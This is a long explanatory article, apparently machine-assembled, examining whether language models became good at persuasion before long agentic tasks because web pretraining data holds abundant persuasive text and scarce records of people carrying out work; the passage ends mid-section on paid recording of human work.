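# Persuasive Text and Missing Action Records in Language Model Training Data

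## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the passage and starts again. Chatbots work this way, and so do agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line and left to use them over many steps.

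*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. AI has been slower to learn work that requires repeatedly acting, checking the result and changing course, although the length of tasks that agents can finish has grown rapidly. One explanation is that models learned to argue before they learned to act because they learn from web text, which includes many advertisements, opinion pieces and reviews but few records of people carrying out long jobs.

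### How a model learns from text

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage by far. The model reads a passage, predicts each token from the ones before it, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the average loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or success.

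The formula also shows why the mix of text might matter. If a corpus contains several kinds of text, the total loss is the sum of each kind's average loss multiplied by its data share, the fraction of tokens that belong to it. A kind with 20% of the tokens therefore has two hundred times the weight of a kind with 0.1%. This gives some initial reason to believe the explanation, but not a strong one, because what a model learns from one kind of text can carry over to another, and a model that predicts a kind of text well may still be unable to do what the text describes.

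Most pretraining text comes from the web. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes leading models as relying overwhelmingly on crawled pages, which open research projects usually take from Common Crawl's public archive. Developers add code, books and scientific papers. *No Second Run* (2026), the report by SII and Xinxu AI on their model 801-30B-A3B, describes a recent mixture. Web text made up 48% of the first 7 trillion tokens and code 20%. For the next 4.5 trillion, the developers cut web text to 23% and raised papers to 20%, books to 17% and question-and-answer text to 10%.

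Many developers now follow pretraining with midtraining, which keeps the next-token objective but uses a chosen mixture of data and much longer passages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA pretrains its Nemotron models on passages of about 8,000 tokens. A software project's history often runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so splitting it into short passages can put a mistake in one passage and its correction in another. Midtraining on passages of 256,000 tokens can keep both together.

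Post-training is the last stage and shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates chosen examples of responses or task runs. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and a reward strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The boundaries between stages vary in practice. For 801-30B-A3B, agent runs made up 15% of the final 200 billion tokens of what its developers call pretraining. That is about 30 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the whole run. Other developers would call that final part midtraining.

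### A review and a logbook

Suppose someone buys a home router, struggles with it for a day, and then writes in a review that the signal reaches the attic, setup is fiddly, and the cheaper model is the better buy. The review is a persuasive artifact, meaning a finished text written to change what a reader believes, wants or does, and published without a record of the work that produced it.

An action trace is an ordered record of someone pursuing a goal, including what they saw, what they did, what happened and how they corrected course. Suppose the same buyer had kept one. At nine o'clock, the buyer compares three routers and rules one out because it lacks a port. At noon, the chosen router shows a red light. The buyer restarts the modem, but the light stays red. The buyer then calls the internet provider, which finds that the account points to the old device and changes the setting. The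 light turns green. Upstairs the connection drops, so the buyer moves the router to the hallway and runs the speed test again.

By learning to predict the next token in the review, a model learns how a verdict on a router sounds and how a writer supports it. The review reduces the buyer's failed attempts, and what the buyer did after them, to the word "fiddly". In the log, the words after "still red" begin the buyer's next move, so predicting them means predicting what a person does after a failed attempt.

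*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive AI, defines persuasion as influence that appeals to someone's "cognitive or decision-making processes" and that the person could in principle resist. This definition covers both honest argument and manipulation, so a persuasive artifact need not deceive anyone. It also need not succeed in persuading anyone. Much text is neither a persuasive artifact nor an action trace, including most encyclopedia entries, fiction, and source code.

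The defining feature of an action trace is a loop of acting and observing. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes this loop for agents: the agent infers a next step, takes it, observes the result, and uses that observation to inform the following step. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, an invented record of an agent building a calculator program with two files, a main script and a file of arithmetic functions. The agent works out that the script depends on the functions file, has that file written first, opens it to see what it defines, and then writes the script. The paper calls a finished software repository the "terminal state of an intricate intellectual process", and nearly all of that process is missing from the repository.

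Partial traces fall between the two, keeping some steps and losing others. A commit history (the sequence of saved changes to a program) preserves the order of the edits but usually omits the reading and failed attempts between them. A build log contains the machine's output but not the programmer's reasons. Tutorials are further from a full trace because, although they put steps in the right order, they typically show nothing going wrong. *MidTool* (2026), a method for generating training data about tool use, mines technical documents that have the same limitation. Many of them show tools and workflows "without containing explicit interaction traces".

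Missing records of process could harm a model's ability to act more than its ability to persuade, even if both kinds of record were equally rare. An advertisement leaves out the discarded drafts and focus-group tests behind it, but the finished text is what persuades, so a model that imitates a good advertisement has made one. Fixing a router takes actions that a model doesn't perform by imitating the sentence "the router now works". This difference could support the explanation.

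### Four premises and their tests

Spelled out, the explanation rests on four premises:

1. Persuasive text is abundant in pretraining data.
2. Action traces are scarce in it.
3. A model's abilities follow what its training data contains.
4. Later training does not cancel the imbalance.

Wettig and colleagues show one way to measure how much persuasive text there is. They sorted web pages into 24 categories by topic and, separately, into 24 by format, meaning a page's style, intent and venue. A large model labelled sample pages, and small classifiers trained on those labels then sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens. Topic and format were nearly independent, with an overlap of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This matters because whether a page is persuasive is tied to its format, which can't be inferred from its topic. A page about routers, for example,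 may be an advertisement, a manual or a complaint.

Limited access to training data makes persuasive text hard to count. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, examined 41 model releases and found that only three documented the domains in their data. All three were among the 14 fully open projects in the sample. The other 27 releases offered downloadable weights but were not fully open. Counts of persuasive text therefore describe open corpora, and applying them to the leading commercial models assumes that those models were trained on similar data.

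Whether action records are scarce also depends on how strict the definition is. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) searched about 250,000 segments of ordinary text for procedures with several steps and concluded that such text is a large and neglected source of agent training data. This challenges the claim of scarcity if a written procedure counts as an action record. A stricter count would exclude these documents because they supply only the workflow, and the method has to define the tools and use a model to generate the attempts, replies and repairs. Even if action records are a tiny fraction of the training data, a tiny fraction of ten trillion tokens may still be billions of tokens, perhaps enough to learn from.

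Counting cannot show that a model's abilities depend on its training data. That takes an experiment that changes only the data. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes such a procedure for facts, in which researchers choose test questions, add or remove the training documents relevant to them, and measure what the model learns. The changes had a consistent effect in the expected direction, but adding relevant documents did not guarantee that the model learned a fact, and removing them did not always prevent it. Skills are harder to test this way because a fact can be stated in one sentence, while the text that teaches a model to argue or to recover from an error is presumably scattered across millions of pages. A matching experiment for skills would need to remove persuasive text as a category and test whether persuasion declines more than other abilities. It would also need to add action traces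 and test whether they help an agent more than the same number of tokens of other good text.

A developer can test whether later training cancels the imbalance by giving two models different data early on and identical training afterwards. Singhal and colleagues did this by midtraining one copy of a base model on a mixture of software-engineering data that included agent traces and leaving another copy as it was. They then put both through the same supervised fine-tuning and compared their scores on agent tasks. If fine-tuning made up for what the second copy had missed, the two copies would score the same. A complete test would continue through reinforcement learning. It would also need a persuasion arm because developers can use reinforcement learning to reward persuasive output directly, as Jones and Bergen point out, so a finished model might argue well for reasons that have little to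 do with the advertisements in its pretraining data.

### Who has argued it

Jones and Bergen's review states the persuasion half of the claim most clearly. They note that some training data contains language designed to persuade, and suggest that models could pick up its styles in pretraining, including strong argument, rhetoric and emotional appeal. They refer only to "some" data, give no count, and present this as one of many possible reasons for AI persuasiveness, alongside broad factual knowledge, low cost and the ability to tailor a message to its reader.

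The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *Persuasion Tools*, written when the language model GPT-3 was new, argued that powerful persuasion tools might arrive before artificial general intelligence, a prediction similar to the combined claim. It based this on the fast progress of language modelling, new ways of measuring traits such as a user's ideology, and the quick feedback that a system talking to millions of people would receive. The argument does not rely on the share of persuasive text in the training data, so someone could accept the forecast and reject the data explanation.

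Model developers make the other half of the claim, that records of actions are missing. Singhal and colleagues write that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a technical report on a model for command-line agents, describes suitable agent runs as scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks. Zeng and colleagues go further and blame the missing process for models' difficulties with complex software. Each group is introducing a method for supplying the missing data, which gives it a reason to stress the shortage, although these developers are also the people who have looked inside the corpora. None of them compares the shortage with a surplus of persuasive text.

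No published work appears to state the combined claim in full. It joins two arguments that different people made for different purposes. No one has separately defended the comparison between them, which is the part that would explain an uneven profile.

### A strong and a weak reading

On the strong reading, the imbalance is the main cause of the uneven profile, so balancing the corpus would remove most of the unevenness. Rival explanations, such as the ease of collecting feedback on a short conversation, would account for the rest.

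On the weak reading, the imbalance set the starting point for later training. A model trained on a great deal of argument and few records of work could still become a competent agent, but it would need more fine-tuning and more rewarded attempts than it would to become a competent advocate. Singhal and colleagues cite a result that fits this reading. After midtraining on code changes and synthetic agent interactions, the coding model Kimi-Dev needed far fewer fine-tuning tokens than the raw base model to reach the same agent performance. *No Second Run* describes pretraining in similar terms. It reports that a model with a lower initial score can overtake a stronger one once both have had enough fine-tuning, and it therefore judges a base model by its headroom, meaning what the model can become after further training.

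The two readings differ on what should happen as post-training increases. If the imbalance only sets a starting point, the disadvantage of a model that saw few action traces should shrink with more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On the strong reading, much of that disadvantage should remain. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned with two budgets, 33 billion and 100 billion tokens, so their experiment can partly test whether the disadvantage shrinks. Even a lasting gap would show only that action traces help agents. The strong reading also requires persuasive skill to depend on persuasive text, which an experiment on coding agents cannot test.

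## How much web text is written to persuade?

Pages that mainly sell or promote something make up about a fifth of the tokens in a large, cleaned web corpus. If blogs, comment threads and essays also count as persuasion, the share rises to almost three fifths. Both figures come from the format labels of Wettig and colleagues. The gap matters for the first premise, that persuasive text is abundant, because quality filters remove much of the promotional text and most of the uncertainty is about the blogs, comment threads and essays.

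### Counting by format

Wettig and colleagues began with about 1.6 trillion tokens of raw Common Crawl text. They cleaned it with rule-based filters and removed duplicate pages, which left 200 billion tokens. Their percentages therefore describe text that a developer might train on, and the uncleaned web probably contains more spam. The raw text came from the DataComp-LM collection. Its crawls run from 2013 to 2022 according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), so the text predates the wide use of chatbots to write web pages.

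To define their 24 formats, the researchers reviewed existing web directories, drafted categories and had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, sort sample pages. They then revised the definitions where the model was uncertain, for instance by merging comment sections and discussion forums into one format. To label the whole corpus, they trained a classifier with 140 million parameters, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. The classifier gives each page one label, for its most prominent format.

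On test pages, the classifier chose the same format as the large model 91.8% of the time, and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst. These scores cover only the 79% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. The rest probably include many of the pages that matter most for estimating how much text is persuasive, such as a guide that turns into a sales pitch. Even on the confident pages, the large model repeated its own format label only 97% of the time when the researchers shuffled the order of the categories and examples.

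All of this measures agreement between models, and people might sort the pages differently from the models and from each other. Six people labelled a total of 1,150 pages for *Essential-Web v1.0*, and their agreement with one another ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, each person agreed more closely with two language models than with the other people. The scores are averages over four properties, including format, but they suggest that even careful readers would not arrive at the same count.

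The table shows the percentage of tokens in each of the eight formats most relevant to persuasion. Its last two columns show the shares that remain after each of two quality filters.

| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Organisational news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
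| Organisational "about" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Strict total | 20.7 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonfiction writing, including editorials | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Loose total | 58.5 | 43.1 | 55.7 |

The strict total covers formats usually used to sell, promote or recommend. Product pages make up more than half of it. Organisational news means press releases and blog posts from companies, universities and agencies. The loose total adds three formats in which people often argue for something. Personal blogs are the largest format in the corpus and hold more text than the strict total, so the result depends heavily on how they are counted.

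### Why format does not settle intent

A format label describes where a text appeared and in what style, which is only a clue to why someone wrote it. The strict total includes some text with little persuasive purpose. For example, Wettig and colleagues class university course descriptions as product pages, and a government agency's announcement of new opening hours would be organisational news. The total also leaves out product catalogues, which fall under content listings (7.9% of tokens), lists of the ten best hotels, which fall under listicles (3.1%), and speeches, which fall under audio transcripts (2.5%).

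Because of such omissions, the amount of persuasive text could exceed even the loose total, although that total certainly overstates the amount in the eight formats it counts. Nonfiction writing includes obituaries and memoirs as well as editorials. A personal blog may argue against a new bypass or describe a holiday, and a comment section may contain a quarrel about immigration or advice on fixing a leaking tap. If a quarter of the text in the three added formats is meant to persuade, the total is about 30%. If half is, the total is about 40%. The format labels give no basis for choosing between these estimates.

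Some writers also disguise their intent. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) studied advertorials in news outlets, which it describes as advertising that imitates journalism. It compared 300 problematic advertorials with 300 benign advertisements and 300 news articles. The advertorial sites focused on text for the reader and mostly lacked complex page structure, search-engine markup and connections to advertising and tracking services. Those differences are in a page's code, but Wettig and colleagues' classifier receives only the page's address and text. It could therefore easily classify an advertorial as news, a format that neither total includes.

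Labelling documents by purpose would help measure how much web text is written to persuade. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, trained small models to label documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias, a five-level scale for how far commercial interests affect a text's objectivity. They released labels for more than three billion documents from several major training corpora, which researchers could use to find blogs and articles that are really marketing. The scale would still miss a great deal of persuasion that isn't commercial, such as one-sided political essays.

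*Essential-Web v1.0* labels the pages in its 24 trillion tokens of web text with Wettig and colleagues' formats and with a separate set of page types that includes "Promotional / Advertisement". A page can have a secondary label in each set, so a how-to guide on a shop's website could count as both a guide and a promotion. Counting the secondary labels would show how much persuasive text is missed when each page gets only one label.

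### What quality filters remove

Developers often filter a cleaned corpus again before training on it. According to Idahl and colleagues, the dominant method since 2024 has been to have a large model score sample pages for educational value, train a small classifier to imitate the scores, and keep the pages above a threshold. FineWeb-Edu established this approach. DCLM-fasttext has a simpler classifier, which uses words and word pairs to score pages by how closely they resemble a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues applied each filter separately to their 200 billion tokens and kept the highest-scoring pages until they had about 30 billion tokens.

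Both filters cut the strict share by more than half, to 8.8% with FineWeb-Edu and 6.3% with DCLM-fasttext. But the three formats that often contain argument, which together made up 37.8% of the cleaned corpus, fell only to 34.3% with FineWeb-Edu and rose to 49.4% with DCLM-fasttext. The share of nonfiction writing, which includes editorials, roughly doubled with FineWeb-Edu and nearly doubled with DCLM-fasttext. DCLM-fasttext also raised the shares of blogs and comment sections, probably in part because its reference collection includes posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

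Since each filter kept about 15% of all tokens, the shares also show how much of each format survived. FineWeb-Edu kept about 31% of the nonfiction writing and 5% of the product-page text, while DCLM-fasttext kept about 25% and 4%. Topic shares shifted in a similar direction. Politics rose from 7.9% of tokens to 8.5% with FineWeb-Edu and 12.4% with DCLM-fasttext, and fashion and beauty, a heavily commercial topic, fell from 2.4% to under 1% with either filter.

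The two filters therefore remove sales text more than argumentative text, although neither targets persuasion. If the data explanation is right and models learned to persuade from filtered web text, they probably learned more from essays, blogs and discussions than from advertisements. Persuasion is hardest to count in those formats, which makes the premise difficult to test.

Developers who choose pages by type can produce the same pattern deliberately. A filter for mathematical text in *Essential-Web v1.0* accepts personal blogs, comment sections and nonfiction writing but none of the five formats in the strict total. Wettig and colleagues got a less lopsided result when they searched for the mixture of formats that would most help a small model on two benchmarks, one of academic knowledge and one of common sense. The strict formats made up only 6.8% of the predicted mixture, but it also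 reduced nonfiction writing, to 4.5%, and the other two argumentative formats. How much argumentative text remains therefore depends on what the developer is selecting for.

Some sales content also survives in other formats. Idahl and colleagues point out that a document can score well on educational value and still have a heavy commercial bias. Tone labels do not show how often this happens. In *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, Monson (2026) labelled 10.18 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu in short chunks and found that "matter-of-fact" applied to 83.58% of the chunks and "Informational" to 79.82%. These figures are consistent with a corpus that has lost most of its sales copy. But a chunk carries almost 15 labels on average, and a sober editorial or a well-written product description could receive both of these, so the figures do not limit how much of the text could be persuasive.

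Processing does not always remove sales pages. In the newer *FLUX* (2026), which uses Wettig and colleagues' scheme, product pages make up 14.36% of the corpus and are one of its three largest formats. That is more than their 11.5% share of the older cleaned corpus, and more than the whole strict share that remained after either filter. *FLUX* nevertheless reports that low-value categories remain minimal after preprocessing. Developers who use such a corpus would be training on a good deal of sales text as well as argument.

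### Counts by register

Linguists sort texts by register, a variety of language suited to a situation, such as a news report, a sermon or a song lyric. Register is more useful than format for identifying persuasive text, because "opinion" describes what a writer is doing, while "personal blog" mainly describes where the writing appeared.

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts by register for the English part of HPLT v2, a corpus that draws on the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. Informational persuasion, which covers advertisements and commercial sites, has about 421 billion tokens. Opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, has about 416 billion. The nine main registers total roughly 2,850 billion tokens, so these two make up about 15% each and about 29% together. The researchers used a deduplicated version of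 the corpus without further cleaning, because cleaning rules might have affected some registers more than others.

These percentages are rough because the classifier can give a page several registers or none, so the sum counts some pages more than once and omits others. A subcategory can also have more tokens than the register it belongs to. Descriptions of things or people are listed at 781 billion tokens, but informational description, which should include them, is listed at 695 billion. Still, 29% is a plausible middle figure for web text before quality filtering. It is above the strict format total, which excludes editorials and opinion blogs, and well below the loose one, which includes all blogs regardless of purpose.

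Human annotators got different results. *Beyond the English Web* (Repo, Skantsi and colleagues, 2021) compares the CORE corpora, which are hand-labelled web collections in four languages. The English one has 48,452 documents, and the others have about 2,000 each. The table gives percentages of documents.

| Label | English | Finnish | French | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational persuasion | 2.75 | 20.04 | 24.15 | 16.82 |
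| Opinion | 16.23 | 15.23 | 6.33 | 6.60 |
| More than one register | 11.74 | 0.00 | 14.19 | 13.93 |

Informational persuasion is six to nine times as common in the other three languages as in English. Language alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the share in the HPLT count is about 15% for English too. Repo and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from how each collection was compiled. The French and Swedish documents are random samples from Common Crawl, for example, while the English corpus came from an earlier project with its own methods.

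The share of persuasive text also depends on whether documents or words are counted, partly because sales pages tend to be short. In the French corpus, persuasion pages average 325 words, compared with 703 for all documents, so they make up 24% of documents but only about a tenth of the words. In Finnish, they make up 20% of documents and between 8% and 9% of the words. English opinion pages are longer than average, so they make up 16% of documents but nearly a quarter of the words. Because models train on tokens, counting documents tends to overstate the share of advertising in training data and understate the share of opinion.

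Describing a product is also hard to separate from selling it. A hotel's page about its rooms and breakfast does both. When Repo and colleagues trained a classifier on English pages and ran it on Finnish and French ones, it labelled only 12% of the Finnish persuasion pages and 17% of the French ones as persuasion. It labelled 53% and 48% as informational description. Classifiers trained on pages in the same language correctly labelled 67% and 73% of the persuasion pages. The researchers link the failure partly to the small number of persuasion pages in the English data, though English annotators may also have drawn the boundary in a different place. The HPLT v2 classifier was trained on CORE pages in several languages, which could help explain why it found so much more persuasion in English than the English CORE annotators did.

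Pages that mix purposes widen the disagreement. The CORE table lists them in a separate row, the HPLT count includes them in every register they belong to, and Wettig and colleagues assign each to one format. Suppose a page reviews a tent and links to a shop that sells it. The CORE table counts it in neither persuasive category, the HPLT count may include it in both, and Wettig and colleagues count it once if it is labeled "user review" or "product page".

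*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) labels registers in 104 languages, using crawls up to 2025. Narrative, especially news, tends to be the most common register. In the larger European languages, however, informational persuasion equals or exceeds it, and a sub-register called "Description with Intent to Sell" is prominent. In the previous version of the corpus, the most frequent sub-registers were blogs and encyclopedia articles. Oepen and colleagues think the change probably comes from removing near-duplicates across all the crawls together, instead of within each crawl or collection. They did not make this change for English, so the result is weak evidence about English text, but it suggests that the method of deduplication can change which registers rank highest.

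The share of persuasive text also varies between closely related languages. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports that promotional text makes up 12–20% of the Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian web corpora and a smaller share of the other South Slavic corpora. News is the largest genre in all of them.

Despite these disagreements, every count that covers both selling and opinion shows a large amount of persuasive text. The two CORE registers together make up 19% to 35% of documents, and the HPLT figure is within that range. The first premise therefore holds for web text before quality filtering. After filtering, it is better supported for argument than for advertising.

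### From web corpora to finished models

All these counts describe open web corpora, but leading developers do not publish their full training mixtures. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that disclosure is declining as datasets grow. A commercial developer might filter out more sales copy than FineWeb-Edu or keep more argument than DCLM-fasttext, and outsiders would have no direct way to tell.

Web text is also only part of a modern training mixture. For a rough sense of scale, the published mixture for 801-30B-A3B includes about 3.4 trillion tokens of web text in a first phase of 7 trillion. If that text resembled Wettig and colleagues' cleaned corpus, the strict formats would account for about 700 billion tokens, or 10% of the phase. If it resembled the output of DCLM-fasttext, they would account for about 210 billion, or 3%, and nonfiction writing would add another 370 billion. Books and papers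 would add more argument, which web counts leave out. Even 210 billion tokens is about seven times the roughly 30 billion tokens of agent runs that the same developers added near the end of training.

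## How rare are records of people carrying out long tasks?

Complete records of people carrying out long tasks appear to be very rare in web text, but the evidence is mostly claims by people who build agents. The format and register schemes used to count persuasive text have no category for such records. Partial records are much easier to find, at least in software, where NVIDIA alone assembled more than 200 billion tokens of them. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on how much of a task a record must include.

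### The parts of a trace

The router buyer's log has the five parts of a full trace: a goal (a working connection), an observation (the red light), an action (restarting the modem), a result (the light stays red) and, when something goes wrong, a correction (calling the internet provider).

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), in which ByteDance describes an agent that operates computers and phones through their screens, gives a compact notation for a trace:

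τ = {(t₀, a₀, o₀), (t₁, a₁, o₁), …, (t_T, a_T, o_T)}

Each step has reasoning t, an action a, and the observation o that comes back. The goal is outside the brackets, as the instruction the agent receives. Reasoning is an addition to the five parts. A video shot over the router buyer's shoulder would show the restart but not the buyer's suspicion that the modem was at fault.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for office and software work, distinguishes this sequence of actions and feedback from its outcome, such as a report or an updated record. Most published text is an outcome without a record of the actions and feedback that produced it.

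The table shows which of the five parts common kinds of text contain. The entries describe typical documents, and individual ones vary. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other programmers usually review before it is added to the program.

| Kind of text | Goal | Observation | Action | Result | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Yes | Rarely | As an instruction | As a promise | Rarely |
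| Documentation | Rarely | No | As an option | As a promise | No |
| Forum question with answers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Pull request | Yes | Rarely | Edits only | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Commit history | Briefly | No | Edits only | No | Without reasons |
| Build log | No | No | Commands only | Yes | No |

### Instructions are not records

Instructional text is fairly common. In Wettig and colleagues' cleaned corpus, tutorials make up 3.6% of tokens, question-and-answer forums 0.8%, customer support pages 0.8% and documentation 0.6%. Together, these categories contain about 12 billion of the corpus's 200 billion tokens. Myntti and colleagues' how-to register, which covers recipes and other instructions, contains about 100 billion tokens, or about 3.5% of the total for their nine main registers. This is close to the tutorial share in Wettig and colleagues' corpus,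 even though the two groups used different corpora and classifiers.

Very little of this text records people carrying out tasks. A model can learn the normal order of steps from tutorials, but much less about how to recover from a failed step, because tutorials rarely show one. Troubleshooting guides come closer to showing recovery because they pair symptoms with remedies, but their writers have usually left out the remedies that didn't work.

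Forum threads are more promising. Someone states a goal, pastes in an error message, lists what they have tried, receives a suggestion and sometimes reports whether it worked. A thread normally covers one obstacle, though, rather than the whole job. Similar threads also appear in the much larger comment-section format, which includes general discussion forums. Some personal blogs follow a project for months, but format labels don't separate them from other personal blogs, so these tables don't show how many such records exist.

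Quality filters increase the share of instructional text. FineWeb-Edu raised tutorials from 3.6% of tokens to 6.7%, and DCLM-fasttext raised them to 5.1%. DCLM-fasttext also more than tripled the share of question-and-answer forums, to 2.6%. The effect on records of work is unknown, but a filter that selects for educational value would probably score a clean explanation of how to fix a boiler higher than one person's rambling account of trying to fix one.

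### Testimony instead of a count

Developers are more definite that these records are rare. Singhal and colleagues find almost no agent interactions in typical pretraining corpora, and give NVIDIA's own Nemotron corpus as an example. ByteDance's team contrasts rare agent records with abundant mathematical and coding data. It also found that public recordings of people and agents using software ran out quickly, and that Chinese-language applications had especially little coverage.

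Neither group gives a figure, and both describe material suitable for training agents, which is a narrower category than records of people at work. Few agents based on language models existed before 2023, so a corpus of older web pages would contain almost no records of their runs. Their scarcity is not evidence that the corpus lacks people's accounts of repairs, experiments or renovations.

The studies that sorted web text also don't show how rare these records are, because neither Wettig and colleagues nor Myntti and colleagues counted action traces. Wettig and colleagues wanted every category to be reasonably common in the corpus, so the lack of a format for work records weakly suggests that such records are uncommon. But they also started from existing web directories, which list sites by subject and would be unlikely to have a category for logs of people working.

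Counting traces directly would be hard to do accurately. Suppose one page in a thousand contains a trace, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the other pages. In a million pages, it would flag at most 1,000 that contain traces and about 10,000 that don't. A reliable count would therefore need a far more accurate classifier than the one Wettig and colleagues used for formats, or people to check every flagged page. Their classifier can also read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, which makes long records hard to recognise.

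Practitioners say that full traces are scarce in general web text, but these studies have not measured that scarcity. The claim is plausible, since the people making it have looked for such data and then paid to produce their own. It does not support a precise estimate of the imbalance.

### Partial traces in software

Partial traces do have published sizes. The table lists four sources from the mixture that Singhal and colleagues used for midtraining, with each token counted once.

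| Source | Tokens (billions) | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 216.9 | Proposed changes with surrounding code, linked issues and review discussion |
| Diffs | 16.0 | Lines added and removed, some in sequence |
| Build and system logs | 6.5 | Output from machines |
| Agent runs | 39.4 | Full traces made by AI agents |

The table's token count for pull requests depends on how much of the surrounding program each example includes. Singhal and colleagues say that the 12.1 million pull requests could amount to anything from 200 billion to 2 trillion tokens. At the total given in the table, a pull request averages about 18,000 tokens. Much of that is existing code that the programmer may have read, not a record of the programmer reading it. The developers of another model, GLM-5, got a similar average, about 16,000 tokens, from roughly 10 million pull requests with linked issues.

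Pull requests are still the best natural source of corrections. When review comments and successive versions survive, the record shows a programmer proposing a change, a reviewer objecting, and the programmer revising it. The failed attempts before the first version are usually missing.

The diffs come in two forms. About 734,000 examples show several files before and after a change. About 378,000 others follow a single file through its saved changes in order, which makes them true edit histories. These histories come from 6,550 projects and total about 3.5 billion tokens. Most are short, with a median of three saved changes and a maximum of 59. The file contents don't show whether three changes took an afternoon or a year.

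The name "build logs" describes only part of the data. Most of the 6.5 billion tokens are raw system logs, and supercomputer logs alone make up at least 30%. Logs from automated building and testing of software account for at least 12%, or roughly 0.8 billion tokens. A supercomputer's record of a memory fault doesn't show a person pursuing a goal. NVIDIA's team added 632 examples in which a language model diagnosed the problem from the log, to connect events with an interpretation.

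The apparent size of the imbalance depends heavily on which of these records one counts. Myntti and colleagues' two persuasive registers hold about 837 billion tokens, which is about three and a half times the combined size of NVIDIA's pull requests, diffs and logs, but more than fifty times the size of the diffs alone. Neither ratio describes a real training run. The web figures count some pages twice. NVIDIA's team kept only permissively licensed material and, for pull requests, only projects with at least ten stars (a rough measure of popularity), so more partial traces exist than it used. Still, the claim that the web contains almost no record of process holds only if one excludes most of what software projects publish.

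According to Singhal and colleagues, natural software records lack interaction patterns such as using tools over many steps, testing changes and recovering from failures. These are the parts of a record that matter most for long tasks, so the team added runs of AI agents. How those runs affect later performance is a separate question.

Long tasks are uncommon even in that purpose-made collection. In an early snapshot of 859,176 runs, the agent took a single turn in 17% of them, more than 20 turns in about a third, and more than 100 in only 1.6%.

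Other partial traces are harder to measure. Mailing lists and game logs keep events in order, but NVIDIA's mixture has no separate entry for either. ByteDance's team collected instructional videos, which can show a person's actions on the screen, but its description of its sources doesn't include their size. Work outside software also has no obvious equivalent of the pull request. For example, a bookkeeper who traces a missing payment through three accounts doesn't usually publish a record of the search.

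### Why the steps go missing

The simplest reason these records are rare is that people do not write down what they do as they do it, because writing takes time and most steps seem too obvious to mention. When a record does exist, it is often kept inside a company and split across several places. iFeng's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the market for work files, gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. The complaint is in a support ticket, the discussion of the cause in a chat channel, the solution in an email, and the repair in a code repository. A public crawler would usually collect none of this, or perhaps only the repair.

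The records people do publish tend to leave out false starts. Scientists write up the experiments that worked, and a programmer may combine a week of untidy changes into one before submitting it. This helps readers, who want the result, and reviewers, who want a change they can follow. But it means that training data is missing failure and recovery more often than successful steps. A corpus could include every published step of a thousand finished projects and still contain few examples of someone noticing a mistake.

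Pretraining also splits some of the remaining long records into short passages, typically 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. An average-sized pull request in Singhal and colleagues' data would fill more than two 8,000-token passages, and an agent run, at roughly 39,000 tokens, would fill about five. Unlike the other causes, this splitting can be avoided without finding new data.

Agent runs are also awkward to include in ordinary pretraining because they mix the agent's decisions with long tool outputs, such as file contents or test results. Pretraining usually trains the model to predict all of this text, with no loss masking to exclude the tool outputs. Singhal and colleagues say this makes it unclear how to include such runs, so a developer who has them may save them for a later training stage. A search of the pretraining corpus would then understate how many agent runs the finished model was trained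 on.

### Recording people at work

If the steps are missing because nobody wrote them down, developers can pay people to record them. ByteDance's team began with tutorials, videos and existing recordings from the internet, but much of this material showed actions without the reasoning behind them. Models trained only on it tended to imitate the actions superficially and produce unreliable reasoning. In a pilot study, the team tried adding reasoning to the recorded actions afterwards, but this failed because it was almost impossible to work out what the person had been thinking.

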